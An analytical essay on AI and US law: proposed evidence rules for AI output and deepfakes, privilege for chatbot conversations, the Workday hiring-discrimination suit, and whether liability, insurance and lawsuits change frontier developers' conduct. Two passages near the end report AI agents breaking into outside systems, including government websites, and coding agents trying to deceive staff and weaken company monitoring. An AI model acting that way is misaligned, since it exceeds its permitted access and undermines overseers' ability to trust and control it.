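It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies when AI output is presented to the jury without an expert. Suppose a police officer runs a blurry photograph through facial recognition software and testifies that it matched the defendant. The officer may not know how the software works or how often it makes mistakes. Proposed Rule 707 would require the prosecution to show that the match meets the reliability standard for expert testimony.

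The committee that drafts the evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee's chair, Furman (2026), summarises the responses in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. A few commentators saw no problem yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that courts were already receiving machine-generated evidence, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

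Another objection was that the proposed rule might encourage parties to use AI instead of a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that the existing rules already allow this (Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). She has the better argument, because the proposed rule would add a test for evidence that may not face an equivalent one now.

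In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal to cover "artificial intelligence" and require advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain why the system was reliable, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. If nobody could explain how a system reached its answer, the court should usually exclude the evidence unless an expert could explain how the system was trained and show that it made few errors.

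The new definition is still broad, covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That could include a satnav that estimates arrival times. At a meeting on October 15, invited experts struggled to distinguish AI from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

The committee did not send the rewritten rule out for comment. As of May, any version was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by November 3 officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules. Judges can still exclude unreliable AI evidence under existing rules, but different judges may reach different answers.

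The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes but is holding it in reserve. Under the rule, a court would investigate only if the party challenging an item presented some evidence that it was fabricated. The other side would then have to show that the item was probably authentic. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge, which is a reason to wait, although that figure excludes fakes that nobody noticed.

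### Are conversations with a chatbot privileged?

Attorney-client privilege lets people keep confidential conversations with their lawyers out of court. A separate "work product" protection covers material prepared for litigation. People now also ask chatbots about their legal problems, and the first rulings differ on whether either protection applies.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, used Anthropic's Claude to prepare for meetings with his lawyers. FBI agents found 31 of the resulting documents when they seized his devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026). In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them. Attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to keep users'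 conversations and disclose them to others, including the government. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They were not work product either, because Heppner had created them without his lawyers' direction.

A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case from the same month. The plaintiff, who represented herself, had used ChatGPT to prepare. The judge protected her material as work product, reasoning that ChatGPT is a tool and that typing into it does not reveal anything to an opponent.

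The two results are partly compatible, because a person without a lawyer has to prepare the case herself. But together they can, oddly, give someone who represents herself more protection for her chatbot research than a defendant gets when he researches his case between meetings with his lawyer.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* that Rakoff's decision is flawed and threatens the access to legal help that AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant would lose attorney-client privilege by using an AI translator. The example shows a weakness in Rakoff's reliance on a company's privacy policy, since many people also email their lawyers through services that can process their messages. His other ground is stronger, because no lawyer took part in Heppner's conversations with Claude.

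The claim to privilege may be stronger when a lawyer directs a client to use a chatbot. Courts have long extended privilege to some people who help lawyers, such as an accountant who explains a client's finances to the lawyer. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that courts may also treat business versions of AI tools differently if they come with confidentiality guarantees. Until higher courts rule, anyone who discusses a legal dispute with a public chatbot risks having the other side read the conversation. Deleting it may not help, as the fight over ChatGPT logs in the New York Times' copyright case showed.

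### Who is responsible when software rejects an applicant?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. Every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in California in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

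Workday argued that it was not Mobley's prospective employer and did not make hiring decisions. But federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, meaning people or companies that act on its behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on that basis because, if his allegations were true, employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants.

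Lin distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet. An employer can use a spreadsheet to remove every applicant over 50, but the employer chose that rule, and the spreadsheet's maker took no part in the selection. Workday's tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin thought it should make no difference that software did this instead of a person, because otherwise companies could escape discrimination law by automating their decisions. Her ruling leaves employers responsible for their own hiring practices.

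She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact. Under that theory, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification. For example, a tool might favor applicants who resemble a company's current staff. If most of the staff are young, it could reject older people without using their ages.

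In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had said that employers using its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Lin did not think the group's possible size was a reason to keep people from learning about the case. But she had not found that the software discriminated, and Workday could later ask her to break up the group.

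The case appears to have had no trial or final ruling as of early December 2026. Workday has a substantial argument for an appeal, because federal appeals courts in Atlanta and Chicago have held that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Those decisions do not bind Lin. Private suits like Mobley's have become more important since April 2025, when Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority.

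In all these disputes, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible for what the AI produced. The signature on a brief or court order usually shows who that is. A rejected job applicant may not know whether an employer's instructions, Workday's software or a recruiter caused the rejection, and will often need discovery to find out.

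## Do hearings, bills and lawsuits change what frontier developers do?

Legal pressure has changed how some technology companies treat teenagers, and in a few cases the timing of the changes makes the connection fairly clear. There is much less evidence that it has changed how frontier developers train models or when they release them.

### What the theory predicts

Liability makes a company pay after it causes harm, while regulation tells it in advance what to do. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that should decide between them:

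- **Knowledge.** If companies understand a risk better than regulators do, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the companies.
- **Ability to pay.** Liability deters poorly if the harm could exceed what the company owns.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** It also deters poorly if victims cannot trace the harm or never sue.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts act only when something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator has to check careful companies too.

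Liability works well when a chatbot gives one person dangerous advice. The developer knows its product and can afford the damages, and the chat log records what happened. Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because the developer may be unable to pay and a court may be unable to establish the cause. Shavell thought the law was broadly right to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. Liability and regulation can also work together. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) found that regulation alone controls risk imperfectly because regulators don't know enough.

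### A harm the company cannot pay for

A company that is sued can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000 and so take too little care.

Suppose a frontier developer is worth $200 billion and has a 1% chance this year of causing a $2 trillion disaster. A safety programme would cut that chance to 0.5%. How much it is worth spending on the programme depends on who would bear the loss.

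| Who decides | Expected loss without the programme | Expected loss with it | Most worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| The developer, if it is liable however careful it was | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| The developer, if it is liable only for carelessness and the programme counts as reasonable care | $2 billion | Nothing | $2 billion |

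If the programme costs $5 billion, society should want it, but the threat of liability will not lead the developer to pay for it. The last row illustrates Shavell's result that a negligence rule can deter a company with limited assets better than strict liability does, because a company that takes reasonable care is not liable. But that depends on whether a court can recognise reasonable care, which is hard when nobody agrees on how to make a frontier model safe.

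How much a developer can pay has changed quickly. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thought Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, but that Anthropic and other start-ups might go bankrupt. By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* on the blog thezvi. That is enough to cover a $20 billion liability but not a $2 trillion one.

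Courts may also make a company pay less than everything it has. In 2025 Anthropic faced copyright damages that could in theory have bankrupted it, but Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially "Business-Ending" Copyright Lawsuit* pointed out that judges often cut enormous statutory awards and seldom force a major company out of business. If developers expect this leniency, the liability they anticipate falls even further below the harm they might cause.

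Trout concluded that competition distorts developers' decisions at least as much as their inability to pay does. He suspected that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if his company had to hold $20 billion in cash to cover a major accident. This is only an intuition, but it fits the industry's economics. A developer that believes the first company to build far more capable AI will dominate the market may accept a large legal risk to get there first.

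### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can deal with, the developer would pay for that harm, plus punitive damages for the larger disaster it risked. Weil would combine this with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities.

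Suppose releasing a model carries a one in 1,000 chance of a $2 trillion disaster, after which no court could collect anything, and a one in 10 chance of a near miss that does $50 million of damage. The expected cost of the disaster is $2 billion. To make the developer take account of that cost, a court would have to award $20 billion in punitive damages after the near miss, since a one in 10 chance of paying $20 billion also has an expected cost of $2 billion.

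Current law would not allow such an award. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. The Constitution is also an obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be valid, and the award in this example is 400 times the damage.

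Weil accepts two other objections in part. His plan would do little about dangers that produce no near misses, because a developer that expects no near misses also expects no punitive damages. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

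That answer would be hard for a jury to apply. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July 2026 attack, jurors would have to estimate how likely the same failures were to cause a disaster, and which precautions would have prevented both the attack and the disaster. Critics who share Weil's concern about AI have argued that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He is right about the problem, but his solution needs risk estimates at least as good as those a regulator would need.

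### Would insurers make developers more careful?

An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect its customer, charge more for bad practices and refuse the worst risks. Shavell showed that this works only if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is. Otherwise insurance can make the customer less careful, because the insurer will pay. Like a court's monitor, an insurer could inspect a developer's network much more easily than a new model's behaviour.

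Trout reports that ordinary business policies probably cover most of the small AI accidents seen so far. The same policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and more insurers are adding specific exclusions for AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that other insurers are already introducing liability products for AI, but warns that insurance could encourage carelessness unless coverage depends on checks of how the system works.

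Anthropic has told investors that it may be unable to buy enough insurance. In its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, it wrote that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An uninsured developer has more of its own money at stake, which should make it more careful, but it also has no insurer demanding better safeguards.

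Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. Its inspectors could learn from all of them, and each developer would have a financial interest in the others' safety. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says the company did not fund his research. No such insurer exists, and insurance does not appear to have changed any frontier model.

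### OpenAI's parental controls

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT five weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued it over his death.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 | Adam Raine dies |
| August 25 | Attorneys general of 44 states and territories write to AI companies about child safety |
| August 26 | The Raines sue; OpenAI publishes plans to improve its help for users in crisis |
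| September 2 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| September 5 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI about the deaths |
| September 16 | Adam's father testifies to a Senate subcommittee; OpenAI announces a plan to estimate users' ages |
| September 29 | The controls become available |

Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory. If the system detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parents. The controls are optional, and a teenager can unlink the account, though the parent gets a notice (OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025)).

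The Raines' lawsuit probably made OpenAI move faster on parental controls, or at least commit publicly to a deadline. Belanger (2025), in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage*, noted that OpenAI first announced the controls on the day the Raines sued. But OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the work was already under way, and CNN's Eadicicco confirmed that OpenAI had mentioned parental controls before its September post, which added the date. The controls cannot be a result of the Senate hearing, because OpenAI had promised them two weeks before it took place.

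The attorneys general of California and Delaware had separate influence over OpenAI because it needed their approval to restructure its business (Idaho Business Review, *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, 2025). When OpenAI launched the controls, it credited both offices with helping to shape them. It had good reason to please officials who could delay a restructuring worth billions of dollars, even if it expected to beat the Raines in court.

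California later required some of these measures by law. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to offer parental controls, maintain crisis procedures and undergo outside audits of child safety.

### Character.AI's ban on chats for minors

On the day Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. On October 29, 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by November 25. Until then, they could chat for two hours a day at first, and less later.

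The company said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators, and expected to lose about 10% of its 20 million users (SiliconANGLE (2025)). It faced several lawsuits, and five months earlier a judge had let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The Federal Trade Commission was studying how chatbots from the company and six others affect children. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had announced a bill on them the day before. One day is too short to plan such a change, but the company may have known the bill was coming.

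Nobody can isolate the effect of any one of these pressures, but it is hard to argue that together they had no effect. By its own account, the company gave up about two million users, a step it called extraordinary.

The ban may not have made children safer. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about how the company would check ages. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports a Berkeley bioethics professor's warning that suddenly losing a chatbot could put some teenagers at risk of self-harm, though Character.AI phased the ban in slowly.

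### The Meta settlement

The strongest evidence that litigation can change a large technology company comes from social media. On August 26, 2026, eight days into a trial brought by four states, Meta agreed to settle claims that it had made Facebook and Instagram addictive for children, but denied wrongdoing. Teenagers will have daily time limits and no overnight access unless a parent agrees otherwise. Meta will check ages, stop push notifications during school hours and fund independent research. An independent auditor will assess whether it complies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The settlement still needed court approval when the states announced it.

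Under its settlement with the states, Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over 10 years, and another $5 billion if other big platforms adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The full $17.1 billion would be more than 12 times any comparable settlement of the previous four years (Fortune (2026)), but it is only about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The states had sought around $200 billion, according to Associated Press' *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026). The settlement also limits how long teenagers can use the apps, which may matter more than the money.

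Other pressures contributed. A California jury had found Meta liable in March, thousands of other cases were pending, and legislators were restricting social media for children. Meta had also introduced some protections before it settled. Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reported that in May the company emphasised its "longstanding work" on accounts for teenagers. But a company does not normally accept an auditor chosen under a legal agreement when it is free to protect children voluntarily, so the lawsuit is the obvious explanation for that term.

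The extra $5 billion addresses a problem that frontier developers also complain about. If only Meta limits teenagers' time on its apps, teenagers may move to TikTok or YouTube. Under the settlement, the states get more money if they persuade those rivals to adopt similar limits. Attorneys general could use the same incentive with an AI developer that says it can't slow down unless its rivals do too.

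### Effects on training and release

All these changes concern features, age limits and warnings. No hearing, bill or private lawsuit has had an effect comparable to the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the clearest example of government stopping a frontier model in 2026.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September, and on September 28 it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It gave safety as the reason. Its agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites. According to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues, executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of tests. Legal pressure was also increasing. Hawley and Blumenthal had sent their letters on September 9, and Florida asked for an injunction on the day OpenAI shelved the model, too late to explain the pause.

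A company has little reason to say it delayed a model for fear of a lawsuit, so OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule out legal motives. But OpenAI paused training even though subscribers had just filed their antitrust suit over the slowdown, which suggests that the legal effect wasn't strong. The danger it saw in its own models, or the damage to its reputation, apparently mattered more than that suit.

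Anthropic's S-1, filed on October 26, is the best public record of which legal risks a frontier developer takes seriously. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages. Anthropic warned that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that some bills in Congress could nationalise frontier systems or require their shutdown. It also warned that a serious incident at any developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That risk gives each developer a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety.

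Risk sections in company filings are weak evidence of behaviour, because companies list every plausible danger partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. Anthropic's spending commitments are more informative. It has agreed to pay around $450 billion for computing over the next seven to 10 years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Spread over 10 years, that is $45 billion a year, or 30 times its copyright settlement. Thezvi reads the filing as showing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and believes it will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors. A lawsuit would have to threaten much more than past lawsuits did to outweigh those pressures.

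State legislation has had a clearer effect on what developers publish. On December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with the law (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025)). Anthropic had published safety policies voluntarily since 2023, so the law may not have changed its practices much, but California can now penalise it for breaking its own plan.

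### Evidence from other industries

Researchers cannot compare AI development with and without lawsuits, but they have studied sudden changes in liability in other industries. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examined medical implants. Around 1990, a maker of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a cheap material used in them. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by about 36% relative to patents for other medical technologies.

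The fall came because suppliers earned little from implants and risked enormous legal costs. A chipmaker or cloud company earns a great deal from frontier developers, so it is unlikely to abandon them as easily. The comparison fits better when a developer supplies a model to a small company in a risky field such as medicine, where one lawsuit could cost the developer more than the customer will ever pay it.

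Liability can also encourage innovation. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo (2017) found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want safer equipment. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found that, among American manufacturers, higher liability costs were associated with more research on products in most industries, but with less where the costs were very high.

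These studies measure patents or research spending, not injuries, so a fall in patents could mean fewer useful products or fewer dangerous ones. They do suggest that the size of the risk matters and that suppliers may react more strongly than the company that made the product.

### Courts and release schedules

Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and Judge Conway issued the first major ruling in his mother's case nearly 15 months later. In that time OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released at least 10 major models between them, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. Anthropic released Claude 4 the day after the ruling.

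Adam Raine's case has taken longer. Nearly 20 months after his death, no judge appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI could be liable. In that time, OpenAI has released at least six major models, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra, so any ruling on the design of the ChatGPT version Adam used will concern a product several generations old.

A lawsuit can influence a company before a slow court rules, because the company may act as soon as it expects to lose. OpenAI and Character.AI each announced changes on the day a family sued, but these were changes they could make to a finished product within weeks. Changing how a company trains its models takes longer and costs more, and the company needs some idea of what a court will later demand. Weil points out that courts, unlike legislatures, cannot announce their rules in advance.

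### Could legal risk make things worse?

If anything a company publishes can be used in a lawsuit, its lawyers may advise it to publish less. Florida built much of its motion against OpenAI from the company's own disclosures. Insurance could also discourage disclosure. Trout cites critics who found that insurers sometimes encourage customers to hide information.

There was no obvious drop in disclosure in autumn 2026. On October 20, six days after the Federal Trade Commission issued its subpoenas, OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring, according to Lau and colleagues. But outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies kept to themselves, so this is only mildly reassuring. The punitive damages Weil proposes would strengthen the incentive to hide incidents, because a developer that reported a near miss could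 owe $20 billion. A legal duty to report incidents, with penalties for silence, would work better alongside liability than voluntary disclosure does.

Legal risk may also favour large companies. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that insurance requirements can keep out companies with few assets even when their work would benefit society. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) suggests that uncertainty about liability could make providers of AI legal services too cautious. But liability is weakest as a deterrent for the companies least able to pay. Excluding a start-up may be sensible if it could cause a $20 billion accident and pay for none of it, but would not be if it makes homework software.

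The worry about foreign rivals is harder to test. An American court can award damages against a Chinese developer whose model injures someone in Ohio, but there may be few assets to seize, especially if the developer gives its model away. American developers could then bear costs that their competitors avoid, though these look small for most of the changes described here. Parental controls do not slow model training, and even the largest settlement, Meta's, will take less than 1% of its yearly revenue. A court order halting training at one American company would give much more reason to worry about Chinese competition.
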